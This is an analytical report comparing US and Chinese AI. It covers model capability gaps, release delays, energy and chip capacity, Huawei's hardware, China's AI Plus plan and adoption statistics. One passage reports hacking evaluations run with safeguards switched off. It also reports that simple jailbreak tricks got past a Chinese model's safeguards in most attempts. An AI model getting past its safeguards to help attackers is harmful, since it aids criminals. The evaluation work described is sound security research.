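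In April, the United States led by 10 points among closed models, and China led by 11 among open ones. The usual comparison, between the best American closed model and the best Chinese open one, gave an American lead of 8 points. The choice of comparison also changes the gap in months. An American model had passed Kimi K2.6's level five months before Kimi K2.6 was released, but OpenAI had passed Qwen 3.6 Plus's level nearly eight months before that model came out.

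Publishing a model's weights doesn't make it weaker. American companies kept their best models closed, while Moonshot published the weights of its best model. In the United States, the closed model was almost 19 points ahead of the open one, while in China the open model was slightly ahead.

As long as China's best model is open, the usual comparison measures both the gap between the two countries' best public models and the worldwide gap between closed and open models, because both gaps are between the same two models. The two gaps will differ when a leading developer changes its release policy. Meta, which used to publish the weights of its Llama models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model with an ECI score of 155.1. If Meta had published the weights, the United States would have led China by more than three points among open models that month, with no change in either country's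 technical ability.

Older figures for open models can mislead for the same reason. Raschka's chart starts in 2024, and one of its early points is Meta's Llama 3.1, which was 71 days behind the closed frontier at release. That gap was between American companies. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models take about half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before. Open models needed eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and under five to match Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the era of AI agents. But the model that caught up in the first era was Llama 3.1. The series shows how quickly ideas spread from closed laboratories to open ones, and only its later part provides much evidence about China.

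By December, China clearly led among open models. Claude models had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo on dates 84 days apart, so Raschka puts the Chinese and American open-weight leaders about three months apart. This lead depends on very few companies, and it would disappear immediately if OpenAI or Anthropic released the weights of a current model.

K3.1 Pro also fell further behind closed models quickly. At its launch in October, it was second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind. By 4 December, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). If Artificial Analysis used the same tests both times, the whole change came from American models released in those six weeks.

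### Distortions in both directions

Laboratories don't release everything they build, and this probably makes China look closer than it is. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview. Selected organisations got it on 7 April through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model distilled from Mythos. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5. If Mythos Preview would also have outscored K3 on the same index, as Fable 5 did, then K3 was 100 days behind the first stronger American model in restricted use and 142 days behind the first in use inside a laboratory.

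The longest of these figures isn't necessarily the fairest, because Moonshot's staff also had K3 before the public did. The difference between the two countries' release delays is what distorts the comparison. If American laboratories typically hold a finished model for four months before releasing it and Chinese ones for one, the public lag is three months too short. Nobody outside the companies knows the real delays.

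Safety testing is one cause of release delays. scaling01 guesses that more thorough American testing could add another month to the true gap. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are nothing new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, while even if Mythos finished training in mid-February, that was only 114 days before Fable 5's release. This is a good argument against safety testing as the reason open models now catch up faster. But release delays may still distort the current lag, since the American delay could have shrunk and still be longer than the Chinese one.

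Government policy could widen the difference in delays. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing certain closed frontier models, but so far it doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clark reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed that laboratories share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. If American laboratories alone did this and it delayed their releases by a month, China's published lag would shrink by a month even though the models hadn't changed.

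A comparison limited to open models can understate China's position because it leaves out closed Chinese releases. Alibaba already sells Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing its weights, and during that time the model counted towards China's position but not towards that of open models. It was 52 days behind Fable 5.1 when customers could first use it, and 64 days behind when they could download it. If a Chinese company kept its best model closed permanently, a chart like Raschka's would show open models falling behind even if China's position held steady or improved.

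A company can also publish a weaker model than the one it built. Maier (2026) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A poor hacking score for K3.1 Pro would therefore be weak evidence about Moonshot's skill, though it could be quite good evidence about what criminals can download, unless they train the ability back in.

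Hosting causes smaller errors, which usually lower open models' scores. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and run the model through another company. Epoch AI's records, for example, include Kimi and DeepSeek models hosted by the American companies Together and Fireworks. A faulty installation can lower the score without anyone noticing. UK AISI also used outside hosts, and thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Because of how K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their usual tests on it. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on the 41 browser tasks and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

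Safeguards further complicate the hacking results. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which normally block dangerous requests, while K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. This was the right way to find out which developer's model was better at hacking, but it doesn't show which would help a criminal more, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on the protected Claude models. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker Chinese model that complies than from a stronger American one that refuses.

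### Choosing the comparison

Someone who worries about which country will build AGI first should compare the best American and Chinese models, whatever their release policies, and try to include unreleased ones. For K3, this means taking the ECI lag of about five months and adding a rough allowance for the difference in release delays. The open-only comparison is irrelevant here, since China leads it mostly because American companies have chosen not to compete.

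The same comparison is the most useful one for judging influence abroad. A government or company that wants to run a model on its own machines can't choose GPT-5.5 or Fable 5. In December it had to choose among models like K3.1 Pro and Ergo, and the Chinese one was better. Buyers who are happy to use a hosted service can choose among all public models, but they should compare them with safeguards on and consider price. UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both models always solved. At those prices, a five-month lag may not matter much to these buyers.

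The bank from the earlier cases needs to know the worldwide gap between closed and open models. UK AISI describes this gap as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws this way. Because the bank wants to know what will eventually be possible, it should compare closed models without their safeguards to open models as criminals could modify them. It needs the forward-looking lag, which was about five months for Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. The models' nationality doesn't matter to the bank, which would have had just as little time if Amazon, rather than Z.ai, had published an equally capable model.

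## Nvidia's five layers: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications

Even the best model is of little use to a country that lacks the electricity and chips to run it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, makes this point in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026), which lists the layers of AI from the bottom up as energy, chips, infrastructure (mainly data centres, with their land, cooling and networks), models and applications.

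Huang's best-known remark about China was that it would win the AI race. Tom's Hardware's *‘China is going to win the AI race’* reported it along with his complaints about export controls and expensive American power. He later used the five layers to qualify the remark in a talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he says China has twice as much energy as the United States, but American chips are "generations ahead". He says an American data centre takes about three years to build, while the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend". He puts American models about six months ahead overall, but China well ahead on open ones. On applications, he only guesses at public attitudes, saying that 80% of Chinese people would expect AI to do more good than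 harm and that Americans would split the other way.

Nvidia makes its money from chips, the second layer. Huang said both governments had shut it out of China, and he argued that America shouldn't concede that market. Two of his claims help that argument. If China already has all the compute it needs, export controls cost Nvidia sales and achieve nothing. And if American power is scarce, American customers have more reason to buy the newest and most efficient chips. Both claims may still be true, but Huang's numbers change with the point he is making. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called China's computing power enormous and later said that the United States had 100 times more than anywhere else. The chip counts in the DeepSeek case put the ratio at about seven to one.

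### Energy

China leads the United States by a wide margin in energy. Its power plants had 4,160 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of October 2026, up 10.9% in a year, according to official data in Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. China added about 409 GW in those twelve months, three quarters of it solar and wind. The United States added 53 GW in 2025, its most since 2002, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. China's increase was almost eight times as large, or nearly eleven times if the US figure excludes 15 GW of batteries, which store power but don't generate it.

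Those are official counts of physical plants, so the direction isn't in doubt, but it is much less clear how much usable electricity they represent. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) adds that the average Chinese plant ran for 2,406 hours from January to October, about a third of the time and 214 hours fewer than in the same months of 2025. Electricity generation by China's larger producers rose by only 1.8% in that period, as expected from 10.9% more capacity and 8% fewer hours.

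Multiplying capacity by hours gives at most 10,000 billion kilowatt-hours over the ten months, and 1.8% of that is what 25 GW of plants would produce running nonstop. So China's gain was 409 GW by one measure and 25 GW by another. AI could use an amount somewhere between the two. Solar panels produce nothing at night regardless of demand, but some plants probably ran less because demand was too low, and those could supply new data centres.

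Huang's "twice" looks about right for total generation, or even a little low. American power plants will generate about 4,390 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026* (2026).

### Chips

The United States leads by even more in AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Huawei's Ascend 950 has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

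The ratio compares two companies, and each country has others. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers together would win about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. In the US, Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's count. That is more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all the Chinese-made chips in its inventory of China's compute.

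"Made at home" also overstates American self-sufficiency. JPMorganChase points out that Taiwan leads in advanced chip fabrication, South Korea in memory and the Netherlands in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. American companies design the chips and make much of the other factory equipment. The American lead in chips therefore depends on allies, and a war over Taiwan could remove a large part of it.

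Estimates of performance per chip vary more than estimates of output. Tom's Hardware places a version of the Ascend 950 between the H100 and its successor, the H200, well above Epoch's figure. Some of this difference comes from the number format, because a chip does more calculations per second when it stores each number in fewer bits. Huawei's plans support Epoch's lower figure. According to Converge Digest, a system of 8,192 of these chips should do 8 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second in an 8-bit format, or just under 10¹⁵ per chip. An H100 does about twice that in the same format.

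The gap also depends on which chip generations an analyst compares. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found Nvidia's B200 three times as powerful as Huawei's older Ascend 910C. Epoch later projected a gap of about 17.5 times on paper by next year. Huang's phrase "generations ahead" in his talk is therefore fair. But his remark to Patel that China's 7-nanometre chips "are essentially Hopper", the H100's generation, is too generous to Huawei.

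### Data centres, models and applications

JPMorganChase, using data from the International Energy Agency, puts installed data-centre capacity at 53.7 GW in the United States and 31.9 GW in China, a ratio of 1.7 to one. These totals are a poor guide to AI capacity because they include data centres that aren't used for AI. If the United States has seven times China's AI compute, it has about four times as much per gigawatt of data-centre capacity. The gap between the largest sites is even wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

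China probably builds faster, but Huang's only evidence was a hospital, which doesn't need scarce processors as a data centre does. JPMorganChase repeats an estimate from a March 2025 article that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle, though demand for AI has grown a great deal since then. If the estimate was even half right, a shortage of buildings was not holding China back at the time.

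Among publicly released models, the United States leads by roughly three to eight months, with the uncertainty described in the earlier cases. It is unclear which country leads in applications, and Huang's guess about public opinion concerns enthusiasm rather than use.

### Why the layers don't add up to a score

A country's overall score depends on how the layers work together, so simply adding up its marks for each layer may mislead. The layers could combine in two simple ways.

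If every layer is necessary in a fixed proportion, output follows the scarcest one:

Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

Here xᵢ is how much of layer i the country has, and aᵢ is how much of that layer one unit of output requires. A bakery with flour for 100 loaves and yeast for 20 can bake only 20, even if it gets more flour.

If the layers can replace each other, a common formula is

Y = x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · … · xₙ^wₙ

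where the weights w add up to 1. With two layers of equal weight, output is the square root of their product, so a country with half the chips can make up for it with twice the power.

The example below uses invented numbers for two countries. Under the fixed-proportion rule, producing one unit of output takes one unit of power and one unit of chips.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 4 | 16 |
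| Chips | 6 | 3 |
| Output, fixed proportions | 4 | 3 |
| Output, substitution | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Simple sum | 10 | 19 |
| Simple sum, counting chips in tenths of a unit | 64 | 46 |

Country A leads if the proportions are fixed, because B's chips run out first. Country B leads if power can substitute for chips. A simple sum is worthless because its ranking depends on the units. The last two rows differ only in the unit used to count chips, yet the leader switches. Changing the units doesn't affect the rankings under the other two rules.

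Huang has described the layers using both fixed proportions and substitution. In his essay, he calls energy the "binding constraint" on AI and says that every successful application draws on every layer beneath it. He also told Patel in an interview that "every single layer has to succeed". These statements fit fixed proportions. But in the same interview he argued for substitution, saying that abundant energy "makes up for chips" and that abundant chips make up for energy.

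Some of the conflict goes away once "chips" is split into number and efficiency. A country's usable computing power is roughly

C = min(N · f, P · e)

where N is the number of chips, f is the calculations per second that each one performs, P is the electric power available and e is the calculations per second from each watt. Cheap, plentiful electricity raises P, so a country can tolerate a low e. It does nothing for N or f. Power can therefore make up for inefficient chips, but it can't make up for missing ones. Patel pressed Huang on exactly this, asking whether China could make enough chips. Huang answered that Huawei had shipped "millions" and that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips. Mainstream chips go into cars and washing machines, though, and most of the factories that make them can't produce an Ascend.

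### Huawei's many weaker chips

Huawei sells systems that use more chips to make up for less advanced ones. According to Huawei, its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said at the company's 2025 conference that it would meet demand by linking large numbers of chips made with the processes available in mainland China. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend processors by optical cable so that they work as one machine, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the Huawei machine delivers about 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second and draws nearly four times as much power as the Nvidia one.

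Epoch estimates that a B200 equals three Ascend 910Cs, so the 72 Nvidia chips equal 216 of Huawei's. On that estimate, the CloudMatrix has about 1.8 times the computing power but uses almost four times the electricity, or a little over twice as much per calculation. Its electricity costs less per calculation only if the Chinese price of power is below about 45% of the American price. Huang, speaking off the cuff at CSIS, thought that American chip companies might pay four to eight times as much for energy as subsidised Chinese ones. If data centres in China got anything like that discount, the cost of the extra electricity would hardly matter. The quantity would hardly matter either, because matching a one-gigawatt Nvidia data centre would take about 1.2 GW more, which is small compared with what China adds to its grid each year.

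Reliability is harder to achieve. China can't import extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced tools for printing circuits. According to JPMorganChase, its chipmakers get around this with older machines and additional steps, at higher cost, with lower reliability and much lower output. Linking more chips also makes a failure more likely. If each chip independently has a probability p of failing on a given day, the chance that at least one of n chips fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, a 72-chip machine has a failure on 0.7% of days and a 384-chip machine on 3.8%. For Huawei's planned Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips, it would be 56% of days, and for the Atlas 960, with 15,488, it would be 79%. Engineers save a training run's progress regularly and keep spare chips ready, so a failure delays the run without ending it, but the total delay grows as they add chips.

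The more serious objection is that this kind of substitution uses more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China is short of. AI chips need HBM, which is stacked beside the processor, to feed them data quickly. Epoch calls it the key bottleneck in Huawei's production. When Patel raised the slowness of older memory, Huang replied that "Huawei is a networking company" and could join chips together. That does raise a machine's total memory speed, but each additional chip needs its own stacks of HBM. China can use electricity freely to make up for inefficient chips, but the more chips it uses this way, the sooner the memory shortage limits it.

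Converge Digest reported that Huawei plans for its biggest design, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, to reach 524 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second in the 8-bit format. At the planned speed per chip, that would take more than 500,000 Ascends, equivalent to about 260,000 H100s. By the estimates in the DeepSeek case, one such cluster could handle four training runs the size of GPT-5's at once. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei has brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters, but also admits that supply can't keep up. That shortage limits the benefit of an earlier launch.

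### Bottlenecks move

Under the fixed-proportion rule, adding to a layer raises output only while that layer is the scarcest. In the example, country B would gain nothing by doubling its power from 16 to 32, but doubling its chips from 3 to 6 would double its output. Country A gains from extra power only until its power reaches 6, when chips become the limit.

China today resembles B. Its enormous lead in electricity helps its AI companies fairly little at the moment, but it would help them more with every chip they obtained. Patel used this argument to oppose selling them Nvidia's chips, a question discussed in a later case. The United States is closer to A. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability requirement in its capacity auction for 2028–29, according to EconoTimes. Huang advises American companies to build their own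 generators "behind the meter", on the data centre's side of the grid connection. He also says Nvidia works so hard on calculations per watt because power is scarce. In the formula above, a higher e lets a company do more with the same P, so the United States is substituting too, using better chips in place of electricity.

With more power, American data centres would soon be limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). American AI chips also need HBM, and the leading memory makers are South Korean. Even if a utility connects a new data centre on time, the owner may still be waiting for processors because a South Korean memory factory is at full capacity.

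Forecasts of how long each bottleneck will last depend on assumptions that headlines usually leave out. At CSIS, Huang said that China's chip industry was doubling every year while the West's grew by 20–30%, so China wouldn't take long to catch up. If Huawei starts at 4% of Nvidia's output and grows by 100% a year while Nvidia grows by 25%, Huawei would need almost seven years to catch up. That estimate assumes that AI chips grow no faster than the semiconductor industry in general. If Nvidia keeps up with the 2.5-fold yearly growth in AI computing power mentioned earlier, and Huawei doubles its output each year, the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's would grow by a quarter every year.

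Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The forecast takes both companies' plans largely as given, and its figures for Huawei's output depend on where the HBM comes from. If China found a foreign source of HBM, or if its own manufacturers improved faster than Epoch expects, Huawei could make far more chips without improving its designs. Catching up in EUV lithography looks likely to take longer. JPMorganChase cites its own research that no Chinese lithography company will threaten ASML, the Dutch leader, for at least a decade. But China may not need to match ASML to make enough chips for its own use, especially if it accepts high costs.

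American power forecasts are based mostly on what developers plan to build. The EIA expects a record 86 GW of new capacity in 2026, including 24 GW of batteries, if developers finish everything they have planned. From January to June, they completed 22.4 GW of solar, battery and fossil-fuel projects, according to figures in Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* (2026). That is about 30% of the year's plan for solar, batteries and gas, so reaching the record depends on developers completing far more in the second half.

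Cancellations are a smaller worry than delays. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, written for the Environmental Defense Fund, found that developers cancelled 4.7% of planned clean capacity and 2.9% of planned fossil capacity in 2025. They see two larger uncertainties for new gas plants: a shortage of turbines and doubt about how much electricity data centres will need. Doubt about demand matters because the American bottleneck could look worse than it is. Grid planners have to secure power years ahead for data centres that companies have only proposed, and if many of those never open, part of the forecast shortage will disappear.

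## China's AI Plus plan: the gap in everyday use

AI's need for power and computing depends partly on how many people and firms use it, and the Chinese government plans to raise that number. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan, which calls for AI in almost every part of the economy and society by 2035. Some American commentators concluded that China was competing more to spread AI than to build the best model. It is hard to tell whether China is ahead in spreading AI, partly because its own government agencies publish adoption rates that differ by 50 percentage points.

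### What the plan asks for

The plan covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Industry includes farms and service companies as well as factories. Livelihoods include virtual teachers, elderly care and help with medical diagnosis. Governance includes disaster warnings and public tenders.

The AI Plus plan sets numerical targets only for products. It aims for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but gives no percentage for 2035. Smart devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home devices and wearables.

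The State Council didn't define the penetration rate, so the target could mean very different things. China had 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). If 70% of them must own a new-generation device, that is almost 790 million people. Manufacturers shipped just over 100 million such devices in the first half of 2026. At that pace, supplying 790 million people would take nearly four years if none of them already had one. But if the target means 70% of the devices sold in 2027, people could meet much of it by replacing their old phones, without changing how they work.

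To carry out the plan, the State Council promises better models, data and computing power, government purchasing, long-term investment and more tolerance of failed trials. It also wants national "pilot bases", where companies can test AI applications before using them widely. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, coordinates the work, and ministries and local governments write their own versions of the plan. The policy analyst Matt Sheehan judged in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the adoption goals were ambitious but the supporting measures were fairly vague and mostly repeated existing policy.

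Some later plans are more specific. One for manufacturing, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 benchmark companies that others can learn from. Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) followed with a plan for the software industry, which aims for better coding tools by 2028. Local governments have also raised the targets. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) aims to pass 70% in 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80% in 2027.

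### Three official adoption rates

On 1 December 2026, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that AI penetration in China's key industries was more than 80%, citing the NDRC. Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an MIIT official who put adoption at just over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue above about $3 million, the official size threshold. A year earlier, MIIT had expected more than 60% of large manufacturers to be using AI by the end of 2025.

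All three figures could be true. If a tenth of the manufacturers above the threshold are large, and 60% of those and 27% of the rest use AI, the overall rate would be 30%. The NDRC's 80% is harder to interpret, because the agency hasn't said which industries are "key" or how much AI use is enough to count. A factory with one defect-checking camera might count the same as one that has rebuilt its whole production line.

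The 30% figure is the most informative because it is at least clear which firms it covers. It also shows how little outsiders can learn about the pace of change. People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) had already given "over 30%" for June, so the rate might have risen by several points since then or hardly at all.

Targets also give officials a reason to count AI adoption generously. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese cities competed in 2026 to support OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers, by offering cash rewards and free computing credits. Entrepreneurs benefited from official metrics that reward practical applications. This system probably speeds up adoption, but it also rewards companies for calling their products AI.

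More than 30 national pilot bases now exist, which is easier to verify. Zhu Keli, an economist quoted by Xinhua, expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first because the benefits are easiest to measure in those industries. Zhu warned other fields, such as education and healthcare, against putting concepts ahead of results. The published adoption rates don't measure how many hours AI has saved or how much it has raised factory output.

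### Why use might matter more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a detailed theory of how the spread of a technology makes a country powerful. It begins with general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing, which keep improving and have uses in many industries. Most of their effect on national output comes once they have spread through those industries, often decades after their invention, because firms first have to redesign their products, processes and jobs.

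By then the inventor's country has usually lost its monopoly, since rivals can buy or copy the technology. It is much harder to copy a large workforce of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a particular mine, mill or office. Countries whose schools and training institutions produce many such engineers therefore adopt the technology more widely and grow faster for longer, which eventually makes them more powerful.

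Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had no monopoly on scientific talent, but it had many mechanics who could build and adapt machinery. In the second, Germany excelled in chemistry, while the United States trained many mechanical engineers and spread machine tools across its industries. In the third, Japan seemed about to overtake the United States in electronics, but American firms adopted computers more widely. Ding told the podcast host Kaiser Kuo (Kuo (2025), in *Transcript*) that several advanced economies competed over the breakthroughs each time, and the winner was the one that spread them furthest.

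Three cases can't prove a general law, especially as the winners differed from their rivals in other ways. The United States in 1900, for example, had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials. But Ding also has other kinds of evidence. Ding's Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), cited an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. Another study found that measures of how widely people shared information about new products and processes predicted later productivity better than research spending and patents did.

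The political scientist Daniel Drezner called Ding's theory "apolitical" in his review in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Politics could affect the outcome in China. AI Plus is meant to speed up adoption by government order, and Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that success could bring both huge growth and social unrest. A government that feared unrest might slow the programme down.

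### The diffusion deficit

Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, says a country has a diffusion deficit when it is much better at innovating than at adopting innovations. In the 1970s, observers overestimated the Soviet Union because they counted its scientific achievements and overlooked its diffusion deficit. Ding argues that people who count China's papers and patents are making the same mistake.

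To measure the deficit, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a UN agency's ranking of countries, into two groups and averaged each country's rank in each group:

| Average world rank, 2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Difference | 33.4 | 15.0 |

China ranked almost level with the United States in innovation but about 20 places behind it in diffusion. The United States also ranked lower in diffusion than in innovation, which suggests that the indicators account for part of this deficit. The innovation indicators include the quality of a country's three best universities and the research budgets of its three largest corporate spenders, and large countries tend to do well on these because they have more universities and firms. This can't explain why China's deficit was twice America's,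 but it makes 33 places an unreliable measure of how serious China's problem was.

Ding's other evidence was more closely related to AI. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. In 2020 and 2021, the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. The university count measures where AI researchers work, which is only indirect evidence of how many engineers can install AI in a factory.

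Parts of this assessment are now out of date. Ding told the Senate that China was years rather than months behind in large language models, but that is no longer true of publicly released models. Ding also listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese firms had been slow to adopt. China now has about 2 million and installed more in 2024 than the rest of the world combined.

The argument about smaller firms has held up better. In 2023, Ding described an "implementation gap", meaning that small and medium-sized Chinese businesses couldn't use language models cost-effectively. Three years later, Global Times still named high deployment costs and fragmented uses as obstacles to large-scale adoption. A pilot base in Jinan is working on industrial software that is hard to use and poorly suited to real factories. Ding's theory predicts this kind of problem when few engineers know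 both AI and the industry.

China's diffusion deficit, the gap between its ability to build AI models and its ability to spread their use, could have grown since 2023. Far more Chinese people and firms now use AI, but China's ability to build models has also improved very quickly.

### Counting users in both countries

A fair comparison needs the same definition of use in both countries. The two best available pairs of figures for individuals are these:

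| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's estimate, first half of 2025 | 26.3% of working-age people | 15.4% of working-age people |
| National surveys, late 2025 | 54.6% of working-age adults | 42.8% of the whole population |

Microsoft's figures, reported in THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), have the advantage of a single method. Microsoft records activity on more than a billion Windows devices, then adjusts for people on other devices. The adjustment is probably less reliable for China, where many people use AI mainly on their phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also notes that Microsoft has limited coverage in parts of China.

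Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) reports that the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a government body, counted 515 million users of generative AI as of June 2025. Microsoft's estimate of 15.4% implies only about 150 million users among the roughly 970 million people in China aged 15 to 64. Microsoft's estimate for the United States is also low, at about half the survey figure for late 2025. If Microsoft missed the same share of users in both countries, the American lead would be real, but it seems to have missed a larger share in China.

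The national surveys have a different flaw. The American figure comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The Chinese one comes from CNNIC, which counts anyone who used a generative AI product in the previous six months and divides by the whole population, including small children and the very old. China Innovation Watch, a newsletter, compared the two figures and concluded that China was behind. But if nine in ten of CNNIC's 602 million users were of working age, the comparable Chinese rate would be about 56%, slightly above the American one.

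The choice of denominator also determines the time lag. American use had risen by about 10 percentage points in a year, so it was near 45% in late 2024. China's unadjusted figure of 42.8% at the end of 2025 puts it at least a year behind, but the adjusted figure shows no lag.

China is gaining users faster. Its adoption rate, as measured by CNNIC, rose by 25 percentage points during 2025 and had passed 50% by June 2026, when China had more than 700 million users, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The US rate, as measured by Microsoft, rose more slowly, to 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT Home's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

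Many of these users don't use AI much, or don't use it for work. CNNIC found that 76% asked AI questions but only 32.5% used it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides. Using a stricter definition, the research company QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of dedicated AI apps in May 2026 (TechNode, 2026). They averaged 183 minutes a month in those apps, or about six minutes a day. QuestMobile left out AI features built into phones and other apps, so the true total is higher.

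The number of people using each country's models is also an unreliable measure of the gap in everyday use. The Wire China reported that the top Chinese models had fewer regular users than the leading American ones. But American models have customers all over the world, and nobody can count everyone who runs a downloaded copy of Qwen or DeepSeek. There are no good figures for comparing business use, because the official Chinese rates don't specify what a firm must do with AI to count as a user.

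### Does China lead in practical use?

In his October 2025 column *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether the United States was racing "toward the wrong finish line". He wrote that China was surging ahead in AI for manufacturing and making it a standard part of the industrial economy. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, and Kevin Frazier, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, also want the United States to put more effort into practical applications.

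Froman and Ding agree that how widely a technology spreads can matter more than who has the best version, but they disagree about whether China is good at spreading it. Froman points to robots, AI-equipped factories and government targets, while Ding looks at the skills and institutions that determine whether ordinary firms can adopt the technology as leading firms have.

Froman's evidence is weaker than it looks. According to the column, China's 14th Five-Year Plan calls for AI in 70% of key sectors by 2027, 90% by 2030 and 100% by 2035. The AI Plus plan, a separate document, has the same 70% and 90% targets, but they apply to smart devices and agents rather than sectors, and it has no 100% target. Froman also expects AI to power or assist all of China's industrial robots, though many of them contain no modern AI. There is better evidence that nearly half of the manufacturing equipment sold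 in China in 2024 included machine vision, predictive maintenance or autonomous control, but some of those functions are older than today's AI, and there is no matching American figure.

China clearly leads in installing robots, and it may have matched or passed the United States in the share of people who have recently tried generative AI. Neither shows that it leads in using AI across the economy. Ding had already excluded consumer technology from the criticism of China, noting in 2023 that the country had adopted mobile payments very successfully. China could still have a diffusion deficit among firms, even with chatbots on hundreds of millions of people's phones.

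A country can lead at the AI frontier while trailing in use. The United States has the best models but ranked 21st in the world for use in early 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 70.1%, although it doesn't build the leading models. Its residents can use American models over the internet, so they didn't have to wait for a domestic laboratory to catch up.

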